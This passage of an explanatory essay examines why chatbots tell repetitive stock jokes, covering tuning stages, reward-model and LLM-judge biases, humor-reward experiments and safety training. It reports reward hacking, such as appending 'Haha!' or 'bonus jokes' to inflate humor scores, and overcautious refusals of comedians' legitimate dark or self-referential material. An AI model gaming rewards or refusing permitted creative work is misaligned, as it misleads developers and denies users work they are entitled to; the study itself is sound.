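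The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, reasoning, following instructions, writing stories and answering questions on which people's values differ. Joke-telling was not one of them. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
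| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both models that used it, but how much a stage removes depends on what came before. Think had already lost most of its variety when DPO began, while Instruct had more left. DPO might have removed much more if the developers had applied it first.

The SFT examples also came from other tuned models. Think was trained on answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Instruct on answers from a wider group that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If preference tuning had made those answers less varied, Olmo could become less varied by imitating them. A loss of variety during SFT therefore doesn't rule out preference tuning as the original cause.

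Instruct's training started from the Think model after SFT, so its 38 percent loss of variety is not a separate measurement of what SFT does to a base model. The Think model had lost 62 percent of the base model's variety, and Instruct's broader set of examples reduced that loss to 38 percent. Further SFT can therefore restore some variety, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects.

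We can learn little about RLHF from the RL-Zero result, because reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 mostly rewards things that software can check, such as a correct answer to a math problem, rather than what people like. The answers did not narrow drastically even though this training uses no KL penalty, possibly in part because correct answers often earn equal rewards, so the reward doesn't favor one over another. Equal rewards don't guarantee that variety survives, however. On a set of grade-school math problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

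Writing stories is the task closest to telling jokes. The base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones, on a measure that counts similar answers as partial repeats. That number fell to about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept almost all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories over the base model's only about half the time. They may have stayed varied because their training didn't reward better stories.

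After training, Think's stories used more varied wording but became more alike in content, whereas stock jokes repeat both wording and content. Turning off Think's written reasoning made its stories only slightly more varied and had no effect on most tasks.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions. A base model's answers to a joke request may likewise be more varied partly because many of them don't work as jokes.

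Preference tuning had a larger effect when Zhang and colleagues had versions of another open model, Tulu 3, continue poems. The diversity score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. SFT lowered the score by more points, but each stage removed roughly half of the remaining variety. In Olmo 3, DPO removed about 37 percent of the variety left after SFT in Instruct and about 11 percent in Think.

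### What models learn from example answers

The Mistral model that repeated the séance and atoms jokes had gone through SFT but no preference tuning. Its SFT examples came from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers. Stanford researchers generated the answers with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so the Mistral model may have learned those jokes from a preference-tuned model.

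*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* also measures how much the same Mistral model's answers overlap in words and phrases on other tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, SFT raised the overlap from 12.7 to 44.5 for short requests and from 11.4 to 22.5 for story endings. An LLM judge rated the answers higher after SFT in both cases. The paper attributes the loss of variety to SFT neglecting rare patterns in the examples and making the model forget some of what it learned earlier. A modified training loss preserved more variety with the same examples, so the examples can't be the only cause.

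The paper shows no jokes from the Mistral base model, so it isn't clear whether SFT introduced the séance and atoms jokes or only made them more common.

SFT doesn't have to make a model repetitive. Its ideal solution is to give each answer as often as it occurs in the training data, and Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how much the amount of repetition can differ:

|C_model − C_data| ≤ √KL(data, model)

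C is the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. If the data has an effective number of 20 jokes, C_data is 0.05. With a KL of 0.01, C_model can be at most 0.15, so the model's effective number is at least 6.7. As KL approaches zero, the model becomes as varied as the data.

Skobelev and colleagues also used SFT to train four chat models on people's solutions to programming problems. Before this training, the similarity between a model's own solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the similarity between people's, so some models were more varied than people and others less. SFT moved both groups toward the human level of variety.

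Ordinary SFT gives a model much less information about jokes, because a general set of examples often has only one answer for each prompt and few of the prompts ask for a joke. Random errors in the learned probabilities also increase repetition on average. Suppose two jokes should each have a probability of 50 percent, but one training run gives them 60 and 40 percent and another gives them 40 and 60. The errors cancel out across the two runs, but two answers from the same model match 52 percent of the time instead of 50.

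Other comparisons also suggest that preference tuning doesn't always reduce variety. The 2023 test on random numbers found no consistent effect of RLHF, though only for single tokens. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed instructions.

### Stock jokes in the base model's training text

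A base model may prefer stock jokes before any tuning. A famous pun appears on many websites in almost the same words, while most jokes appear on few or none. The model can therefore memorize the pun and assign it a higher probability than any particular new joke.

This could combine with optimization to produce ChatGPT's pattern without a typicality bias. Suppose 10 percent of a starting model's jokes are stock jokes and the rest are new ones that often don't work. If stock jokes score 0.5 points higher, 62 percent of raters would choose a stock joke over a new one. With β at 0.1, optimization raises the share of stock jokes to 94 percent. The raters in this example choose the joke that works, whether or not it is familiar.

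The example assumes that every new joke earns the same reward. In reality, some new jokes would be better than any stock joke, and the exact solution would favor them. But in RLHF, the reward model only scores answers the language model writes during training. A particular good new joke may never come up, while the stock jokes come up repeatedly, so a real training run could still settle on the stock jokes.

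Zhang and colleagues used a simpler example, the names of US states, to compare a model's answers with its likely training text. They counted how often each name appeared in RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models. When they asked a model directly for states, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas, and its answers varied much less than the state names in the text.

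Researchers could do the same for jokes with Olmo 3, because its training text and the versions from each stage are public. They could count the stock jokes in the text and in each version's answers. The base model might not answer a direct request, so it would need a suitable prompt, such as the beginning of a page of jokes. If the base model already told the atoms joke far more often than any other, its training text would probably explain the choice of joke. If it told many jokes about equally often and the atoms joke became dominant only during DPO, preference tuning would be the better explanation. A sharp increase during SFT would be harder to interpret, since Olmo's example answers came from other chatbots.

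## Whether reward models mark down surprise

Preference tuning amplifies differences in the reward model's scores, so it favors stock jokes over equally funny new ones only if the reward model scores the stock jokes higher. This could happen because raters favor familiar text. Even if they don't, the reward model could score clever new jokes as if they made no sense.

### A direct test

We can write the hypothesis as a formula for the reward of a joke y:

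r(y) = a × f(y) − γ × s(y) + c(y)

Here f(y) is how funny people find the joke on first hearing, s(y) is the average surprisal of its punchline under a base model, and c(y) covers everything else that affects the score, such as length. The weights a and γ set how much funniness and surprisal affect the score. The hypothesis is that γ is positive, so the less predictable of two equally funny jokes gets the lower score. If γ is zero, surprisal affects the score only by changing how funny the joke is.

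To test this, researchers could collect several hundred short jokes in the same question-and-answer form and have people rate them, leaving out ratings from anyone who already knew the joke. They could then pair jokes with equal ratings and similar lengths but different surprisal, and count how often a reward model scores the more predictable joke higher. If the true rate were 59 percent, the HelpSteer estimate for people, about 240 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

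A second group of people should choose between the same pairs, to show whether the reward model reproduces a human bias or introduces a new one. Some pairs should contain only new jokes, because stock jokes are both predictable and well known, and a reward model might respond to either quality.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether general-purpose reward models, which score all kinds of answers during preference tuning, mark down surprise. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since several good reward models are public. For now, the evidence comes from other reward model biases, studies of stories, and scorers that researchers built for humor.

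### Known biases of reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a method close to the one a joke experiment needs. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

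The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 percent of cases overall. The rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than half, and lowest for lists, at about 15 percent, because people liked lists too.

The reward models favored jargon more than people did, even though jargon probably makes an answer less predictable than plain wording does. So the models don't simply penalize unlikely words. Their preference for vague answers fits the hypothesis better, since a vague answer avoids specific and unexpected claims.

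The study also shows that a weak tendency in the training data can accompany a much stronger one in a reward model. In a sample of the four reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two answers contained any. Across the five features, the correlation with preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people judging the rewritten pairs. A slight human preference for familiar jokes could likewise become stronger in a reward model, although nobody has checked.

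This method would be harder to apply to jokes. A rewrite can add jargon to exercise advice without changing the advice, but making a punchline more predictable usually changes the joke, so people would have to rate how funny each rewritten version is.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, came closer to measuring predictability. They took 4,800 answers to real users' requests and calculated how probable each was under ten language models. For each model m, they then calculated how typical an answer was of that model in particular:

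Δs_m(y) = s_m(y) − median of s(y) under the other models

Here s_m(y) is the log-probability of answer y under model m, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The difference is high when an answer resembles model m's writing more than the other models'. Its correlation with the scores of five reward models averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. The reward models were therefore slightly sensitive to which model's style an answer resembled.

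This doesn't test the hypothesis, because subtracting the median removes an answer's general predictability. As a quick first check, researchers could use the same data to correlate the rewards with the median itself and compare the results for creative and factual requests.

An appendix to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward scores with log-probabilities for single tokens. Words such as "The" and "A" rank high on many probability lists without being good answers, so a high probability doesn't guarantee a high reward. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the top answers from Google's base Gemma models, but not from the tuned versions or the reward models. The comparison is informal, and the paper leaves a full analysis to future research.

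### How LLM judges rate stories

The best evidence for a penalty on surprise comes from an LLM judge, which developers often use in place of a reward model. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and an LLM judge rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them.

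| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two sets on these qualities, but the judge gave every AI story full marks for originality and creativity. The judge also tended to give less predictable stories, meaning those with higher perplexity, lower scores on all eleven qualities, including surprise. The relationship was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for creativity and surprise.

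The judge's surprise ratings of the human stories had almost no relation to people's (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). But people's ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, most clearly for how effective a story was (−0.23). So replacing the judge with people might not remove the preference for predictable text.

These correlations don't control for quality, so the less predictable stories may simply have been worse. The judge's preference for AI stories may also explain part of the result, since AI writing tends to be more predictable. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, an open model, and others may behave differently. Stories are also an imperfect guide to jokes, because a story's perplexity averages over hundreds of words, while a joke may depend on one unexpected word in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

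Reward models may also be least reliable for the comparisons that matter here. Jiang and colleagues compared reward scores, LLM judges' ratings and perplexity with people's average ratings of open-ended answers. All three followed people's ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. Some drop is unavoidable, because noise makes up more of the difference between average ratings when they are close.

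Errors on pairs that closely divide raters can still have large effects after tuning. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of raters prefer joke A to joke B and β is 0.1, tuning makes A about 58 times as likely as B. If the reward model's scores implied 80 percent instead, A would become about a million times as likely. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still cause much more repetition than scores that matched the raters' actual split would.

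### Telling wit from nonsense

A developer who wants less predictable jokes might reward surprise. Larson (2026) tried this in *Comedic Fool's Gold* while training a model to be good-humored in conversations about office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet. The reward used a language model to predict an ordinary reply and then a reply with a twist. To pass, the trained model's reply had to be far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist, as measured by embeddings. This follows the idea that a good joke is unexpected but still makes sense.

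The measure didn't work. Larson tested it on 50 witty replies and 50 replies whose words he had shuffled. Twelve of the witty replies passed, and so did 13 of the shuffled ones. Given one reply of each kind, the measure would rank the witty one higher about 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Larson then added a fluency check, which used a chat model's probabilities to reject text that didn't look like normal language. On its own, this check perfectly separated the shuffled replies from real text. But a later version that combined the check with the surprise measure also rejected some of the witty replies and failed other validation tests, so Larson didn't use that version for training.

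Shuffled words are easy to recognize as nonsense because they are far less probable than any sensible sentence. ChatGPT's joke about the cat and the snowflake is harder to recognize as nonsense because it is grammatical and has an unexpected ending, as a good joke does. It differs from a good joke in having no second meaning, which can't be detected from fluency or surprise.

A scorer that can't distinguish surprising jokes that work from nonsense will mark down good jokes even if it has no preference for familiar text. Suppose 20 percent of jokes with a very unexpected punchline work and deserve 5 points, while the rest are nonsense and deserve 1. The scorer's best estimate for each of them is the average, 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A stock joke that deserves 3 points then scores higher than all of them, including those that deserve 5.

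In this example γ is positive even though the raters were unbiased. The penalty should shrink as reward models get better at understanding jokes, while a bias learned from raters would remain. The direct test could separate the two explanations by comparing weaker and stronger reward models on the same jokes.

In the same example, the nonsense jokes get 1.8 points when they deserve 1, so a reward model of this kind would overrate nonsense as well as underrate wit.

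Both errors appear in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis from Sweden. Lange trained one reward model on people's ratings of *New Yorker* captions and another on ratings of news headlines that people had made funny by changing one word. The caption model picked the caption people preferred in about 65 percent of new pairs, and the headline model was right in about 57 percent.

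Lange looked at ten of the caption model's worst mistakes. In five, the model scored a generic caption above one that depended on a detail of the drawing. One cartoon showed hunters camped on a mammoth's back. People preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", but the model gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a joke that would suit almost any visit to a skin doctor.

The model also gave low scores to captions with dialect spelling or deliberate typing errors. Some captions in the data ended with their author's online name, and removing the @ sign and everything after it raised the score in 70.5 percent of cases. The apparent penalty for surprise may therefore partly be a penalty for irregular formatting. A text-only reward model may also have lacked the information needed to interpret jokes about a picture.

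On headlines, the largest errors went the other way. When someone changed "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a headline about migration, people rated it 0.4 out of 3 and the model rated it 2.94. Another headline had a butler bringing Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke. People rated it 2.6, presumably because of the many jokes about his hair, but the model rated it 0.23. Lange concludes that the model responded to incongruity but not to whether anything resolved it.

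These are the models' most extreme errors, so they can't show how common each kind is. But they do show that a reward model trained on humor ratings can either overrate or underrate surprise.

Teaching a reward model to reject nonsense can make it worse at judging real jokes. Lange added empty captions, repeated words and similar nonsense to the training data, all scored zero. The model learned to recognize these examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on captions written by people fell by 19 percentage points. Larson's fluency check involved a similar tradeoff.

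### What models learn when trained to be funny

If reward models and LLM judges favor familiar jokes, training a model to maximize their scores should produce familiar jokes. A 2025 forum experiment, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes, with rewards based on how funny GPT-4.1 rated them from 1 to 5. Early in training, Qwen did begin repeating classic jokes.

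This is probably the closest anyone has come to reproducing the stock-joke pattern by rewarding only funniness. But Qwen may have told mostly classic jokes before training, which would have left GPT-4.1 few good new ones to score.

The author then gave GPT-4.1 more detailed criteria that also rewarded originality. Qwen switched to absurd stories and began adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which raised its score. In a third version, the author told GPT-4.1 to score only funniness but to take originality into account, and this also led to absurdity. The author found none of the top-scoring jokes very funny.

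Commenters found that small changes to the request could change a judge's rating. Claude gave one of the jokes 6 out of 10 and then struggled to explain it. When the commenter asked again and added that some of the jokes would be bad and that honesty mattered, Claude gave it 3 out of 10 and criticized it accurately. Judges evidently don't always favor the familiar joke, since another commenter reported that GPT-4o and Claude preferred a nearly meaningless joke about the family history of a sourdough starter to the top joke on a forum for clean jokes.

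In his training runs, Larson rewarded replies that were predicted to make the other speaker laugh. A language model continued the conversation as that speaker, and the reward rose with the probability that its message began with laughter. This reward was easy to exploit. Adding "Haha!" to the end of the reply being scored raised the logarithm of that probability by 6.36 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 580. Larson then removed laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring them, which fixed the problem, although some emoji still raised the reward.

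Three rounds of reinforcement learning improved the model's behavior more than its humor score. The first round hardly changed the predicted laughter. The second gave humor the largest weight in the reward, but the humor score rose by only 0.0032, against a target of 0.015. In the third it rose by 0.0092, and two repeat evaluations found gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086. In that round, conversations that scored zero overall, for example because the model repeated itself, fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. No people rated the results, so it isn't clear whether the trained model was any funnier.

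Lange combined the caption reward model with an explicit reward for surprise and relevance. For a cartoon description x and a caption y, the second reward was:

λ₁ × log p(x | y) − λ₂ × log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the caption makes the cartoon easy to guess, which keeps the joke relevant. The second is high when the caption is unexpected given the cartoon. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

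At a low learning rate (the size of each training step), the model barely changed, and more than 70 percent of its captions were identical to those it wrote after SFT. At higher rates it collapsed and gave the same caption for all 44 cartoons in a validation set. In some runs that caption consisted of the word "sorry". The caption reward model scored such text above the earlier, varied captions, so here the reward led to one repeated answer that was neither familiar nor funny. Rewarding surprise made the collapse happen at a lower learning rate.

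Lange also had 46 people rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, using the version trained at the low rate. They ranked the human caption first 66.4 percent of the time, the SFT model's caption 18.9 percent, and the reinforcement learning model's caption 14.7 percent. The difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorGen* (2026) also found no benefit from preference tuning after SFT, but their SFT model was much stronger. They had larger models write 24 jokes for each prompt in six comic styles, such as a cynic's or an absurdist's, and used an LLM judge to rank the jokes. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the ten best for each prompt. In the judge's comparisons, this model beat several much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Further training with DPO made no significant difference, and a method related to GRPO made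 the jokes worse.

The judge also labeled why each joke won or lost. It described 85 percent of winners as incongruous and about the same share as absurd, and it called 65 percent of losers clichéd. These labels are only weak evidence that the judge rewards surprise, because it assigned incongruity only to winners and cliché only to losers, so we don't know how many losers were just as incongruous. The labels also may not reflect what determined its choices. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study rated stories for surprise too, and its ratings had little relation to how surprising people found the stories.

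When three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, all three agreed on only about a third of the pairs. The LLM judge matched their consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3 percent). Ignoring ties, coin flips would do at least that well about 12 percent of the time. The model's high rank is therefore better evidence that LLM judges rate its jokes highly than that people find them funny.

### The SemEval-2026 humor task

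SemEval, a series of research competitions on language, held its first task on generating humor in 2026. Systems had to write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese that responded to a news headline or contained given words, which made it hard to win with a memorized joke. People then compared the systems' jokes in pairs.

Tikhonov and Ivanov came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Their system wrote 50 candidate jokes for each prompt and chose among them with a preference model trained on people's choices. To build the preference model, they had a language model describe how the jokes in each pair differed, then grouped the descriptions into 17 features. These included a clear punchline, subverting expectations, a fresh perspective and avoiding clichés. A language model compared the two jokes in each pair on every feature, and a simple regression estimated how much each feature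 mattered to people.

The table shows how often the trained model and an LLM judge, which was only asked which joke was better, agreed with people's choices.

| Source of the jokes | Trained preference model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 41% |
| Study with paid raters | 64% | 32% |
| Humor Arena, a joke comparison site | 77% | 37% |

The judge's results are strange because guessing should be right about half the time. If the judge chose a joke from every pair, reversing its choices on the second set would give 68 percent accuracy, better than the trained model. But it may have called many pairs a tie, which would count as wrong. The paper doesn't explain the result, so the comparison can't show that LLM judges have the opposite taste in jokes from people.

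The trained model's accuracy depended on whose choices it was predicting. A version trained on Reddit votes was right 52 percent of the time on the paid raters' choices and 51 percent on those from Humor Arena. Models trained on the paid raters' choices were right 72 percent of the time on Reddit, and those trained on Humor Arena were right 61 percent of the time. But two features helped predict people's choices in all three sets: whether a joke had a clear punchline and whether it subverted expectations.

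## Whether safety training removes risky jokes

A reward model may also give a joke a lower score because it could offend someone, even if the joke is predictable. Developers train for this deliberately by collecting harmlessness data, in which raters or an LLM judge compare answers to a risky request and choose the less harmful one, which is often a refusal. A model tuned on these choices learns to refuse some requests and to leave certain material out of its other answers. Many chatbots also have a separate filter that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them, so a refusal doesn't always come from the model's training.

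### Offense and familiarity

We can add this penalty to the earlier formula for the reward of a joke y:

r(y) = a × f(y) − γ × s(y) − δ × h(y) + c(y)

As before, f(y) is how funny people find the joke, s(y) is its surprisal and c(y) covers everything else. The new term h(y) is how likely the joke is to offend, and δ is the weight of that penalty. An old joke about a drunken foreigner has low surprisal but a high risk of offense, so only the δ penalty lowers its score. Only the γ penalty lowers the score of a new pun about a banana, because the pun has high surprisal and almost no risk of offense.

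Removing offensive jokes doesn't cause much repetition by itself. Suppose a model tells 100 jokes equally often and 30 of them are offensive. Removing those 30 lowers the effective number of jokes to 70. Safety training would have to remove 87 jokes to lower it to 13, the figure for ChatGPT in 2023. If the model's most common joke were offensive, removing it could make the answers more varied.

The penalty can spread to harmless jokes if the reward model scores offense by superficial features. Suppose an offensive joke should lose 3 points, 10 percent of jokes that mention a nationality are offensive, and the reward model can't distinguish those from the rest. Its best estimate is then a 0.3-point penalty for every joke that mentions a nationality. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the likelihood of a harmless joke about Belgians, relative to an equally good joke about atoms, by exp(−3), or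 about a twentieth. Such a penalty would favor jokes about scarecrows and tomatoes, which don't mention any group that people insult.

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which hate speech detectors wrongly suppressed posts by drag queens and posts in African-American English. They also point out that the feedback used in tuning usually leaves out who is speaking and to whom. A reclaimed slur can be acceptable from a member of the group it targets and hateful from anyone else, but a rater who sees only the text has to give one judgment for both.

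### What comedians reported in 2023

Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 20 professional comedians to write material with ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) or Google's Bard. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten joined later workshops online. In each three-hour session, the comedians wrote for about 45 minutes, filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience as a group.

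The comedians found the chatbots useful for quick first drafts and for structuring scenes, but many said they had to supply the humor themselves. Six called the output bland or generic. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". On a standard questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work, the chatbots averaged 54.6 out of 100, where 50 counts as mediocre and 90 as excellent.

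Several comedians also had trouble getting sexual material, dark humor or offensive jokes. One said a chatbot stopped writing dark material because it seemed to treat the requests as a sign of suicide risk. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. A third then asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. The participants saw a double standard, although the requests differed slightly, since the first was for a monologue about a group and the second was for one from a particular point of view.

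The comedians' main objection was that moderation suppressed the people it was supposed to protect. Comedians from minority groups often joke about their own lives, and some use offensive language to mock people with more power. One participant had to rephrase "white supremacy" and "terrorist" because the chatbot wouldn't work with those words. Some also wanted to moderate the output themselves, because an early draft may be offensive even if the joke they eventually perform isn't.

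Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about bias, blandness, censorship and missing context, and they asked about all four, so we don't know how many comedians would have raised these problems unprompted. The participants already used AI in their work, so comedians in general might have been more critical. The participants also couldn't tell whether a refusal came from preference tuning, a filter or something else.

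Blandness and refusals may have different causes. A chatbot can write a dull joke about a subject it discusses freely, and removing a filter wouldn't improve that joke.

### Developers' guidelines and later changes

OpenAI has since changed how its models decline requests. Starting with GPT-5 in 2025, they are supposed to explain briefly what they can't provide and then help as far as they can, an approach the company calls safe completion. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats. These changes address part of what the comedians disliked, though neither was specifically about jokes.

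OpenAI's published guidelines allow more risk than the comedians' experience would suggest. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for creativity, which sometimes means "not always going for the safest or most predictable option". In one example, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas real estate, and the guidelines classify clichéd suggestions as a violation. In another, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and refusing is a violation. Under the same guidelines, a user who asks for rap lyrics about cats with profanity in every line should get them.

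OpenAI does not allow jokes that demean people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. When a user asks for racist jokes, the model should decline and offer sharp jokes that don't attack anyone's race. OpenAI also counts a lecture about kindness as a violation. The advice to be creative has the lowest level of authority, while the rule against hateful content has the highest, so neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override it.

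The default tone may affect which jokes a model tells more than refusals do. The rule is that answers should be polite enough for a user to show them to a coworker, teacher or doctor, unless the context suggests otherwise. Someone who types only "Tell me a joke" gives no such context, so a model following this rule would choose something inoffensive. The joke wouldn't have to be familiar, though, and a new pun would better meet the request for creativity.

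These guidelines describe what OpenAI intends, and its models don't always follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to test compliance and GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Some of the improvement was to be expected because OpenAI had changed the guidelines after training the older models. Guo and Wolfe give no separate score for humor.

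### Stereotypes in completed jokes

Dogra and colleagues found a lot of offensive material in jokes by six open models, although the comedians had complained that chatbots avoided it. The models were from the OLMo-2, Llama and Mistral families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took Reddit jokes that a classifier had labeled stereotypical, removed the punchlines, and kept only the setups that contained no stereotype. Each model then wrote five punchlines for each of 10,000 setups. In one punchline, OLMo-2 7B used the two meanings of "bar" to joke about drunken Irish people.

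A classifier labeled about 55 percent of the completed jokes stereotypical, and an LLM judge labeled 58 percent. The results differed much more for toxicity. A classifier trained to detect hateful text labeled 71 percent of the jokes toxic, while the LLM judge labeled 35 percent. In a separate test on satirical headlines, an LLM judge labeled as toxic about 82 percent of the serious headlines behind the satire. The toxicity figures are therefore hard to interpret, and the true rate could be well below either estimate.

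The choice of setups probably raised both rates. Each setup looked neutral but came from a joke with a stereotypical punchline, so it may have made another one more likely. The results don't show how often these models would produce a stereotype if someone asked for a joke without giving a setup.

Dogra and colleagues report that harmful jokes scored 10 to 21 percent higher for humor. That range is close to the largest differences for individual models, while the average across models was about 6 or 7 percent. The scores came from a model trained on Reddit votes, so they may reflect Reddit users' taste. An LLM judge also tended to rate harmful jokes as funnier, but the correlations were weak, at 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity.

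Evidence from human readers is more limited. Among GPT-4's satirical headlines, 8 of the 39 that people found funny contained a stereotype (21 percent), compared with 5 of the other 55 (9 percent). A difference that small could be due to chance. For ChatGPT and a Mistral model, the funny headlines also contained stereotypes more often than the others, by 5 and 8 percentage points.

If humor scorers favor harmful jokes, rewarding funniness would work against safety training. Training a model with such a scorer alone could produce more jokes that rely on stereotypes, because they would be an easy way to raise the reward.

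The researchers also asked two of the models to complete the jokes "without being offensive":

| Model | Measure | Ordinary request | Asked not to offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | Stereotypical | 61% | 52% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Toxic | 48% | 46% |
| Mistral 8B | Stereotypical | 61% | 44% |
| Mistral 8B | Toxic | 27% | 26% |

The instruction reduced stereotypes by 9 and 17 percentage points but hardly changed toxicity. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humor is partly built into what the models have learned. But the setups may have left few inoffensive ways to finish the joke, and a judge that mislabels ordinary text as toxic could also miss an improvement. Telling the models to speak like famous comedians raised the share of jokes classified as stereotypical from 55 to 59 percent and the share classified as toxic from 71 to 76 percent.

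The researchers expected safety training to make stereotypical punchlines less probable, which would raise their surprisal. Average surprisal was higher for strongly stereotypical punchlines than for harmless ones in the Llama and Mistral models (2.75 against 2.65), but lower in the OLMo models (2.76 against 2.83). Both differences are small. The study didn't compare models before and after safety training, so the training might have removed many harmful jokes but left these stereotypical punchlines.

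### Choosing cards in a party game

*Cards Against LLMs* tested newer commercial models on deliberately tasteless material. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence or answer a question with a card from their hand, and many of the cards are crude or offensive. The researchers took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a person had picked the funniest of ten cards. They gave the same cards to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time, and the prompt allowed profanity and political incorrectness.

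The models picked the same card as the person 13 to 18 percent of the time. Random choice would match 10 percent of the time. Picking the card that had won most often in other games, without reading the prompt card, matched 19 percent of the time. Pairs of different models picked the same card 21 to 45 percent of the time.

We have only one person's choice for each round, so we don't know how often two people would agree. If they agreed 20 percent of the time, a model that matched people 18 percent of the time would be close to a typical player. That still wouldn't explain why the models agreed with one another more often than with people.

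The models also preferred different subjects from people. A card could have several topics, so the percentages in the table overlap.

| Topic of the chosen card | People | GPT-5.2 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and gross-out humor | 21% | 24% | 31–40% |
| Sex | 24% | 15% | 29–38% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity, such as race, gender or disability | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

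In *Cards Against LLMs*, four of the five models picked more cards about sex and bodies than people did, which suggests that safety training hadn't made those four avoid everything crude. All five picked fewer cards about politics and identity than people did, and fewer than random choice would have. This fits training that penalizes offense against groups more than vulgarity. The paper proposes safety training as a possible cause, but the researchers didn't test any base models, which might have had the same preferences.

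Alternatively, the models may have picked crude cards so often that they had fewer rounds left for other subjects. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 picked sexual cards less often than people did and still avoided politics and identity. It favored cards about miscellaneous objects instead. The topic labels, which came from another language model, also don't record how offensive a card is, so some identity cards may be much milder than some cards about bodies.

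The order of the cards influenced every model. DeepSeek favored the third card, Grok the last and Claude the early ones. When the researchers shuffled the cards, a model repeated its choice only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Position can't explain the agreement between models, however, because the researchers compared choices made with the cards in different orders. It probably can't explain the topic preferences either, because when a model picks by position, it picks a random topic, which would make its real preferences look weaker.

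The comedians had argued that chatbots reflect the outlook of a Western, white and male majority. If this applied to humor, the models might agree more with players from that majority. Among 824 players, the researchers found no clear differences in agreement by gender, race or political views, although the sample was too small to rule out modest ones. The players were also mostly Western and had chosen to play this game.

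Refusals were rare. Gemini failed to give a valid choice in 280 of 9,894 attempts, probably because of a content filter. GPT-5.2, Claude and DeepSeek always chose a card. But the offensive text was already in the prompt, and a model could identify it as the funniest option even if it would not write something similar. Harmlessness training mostly concerns what a model writes, so the game may underestimate its effect on jokes.

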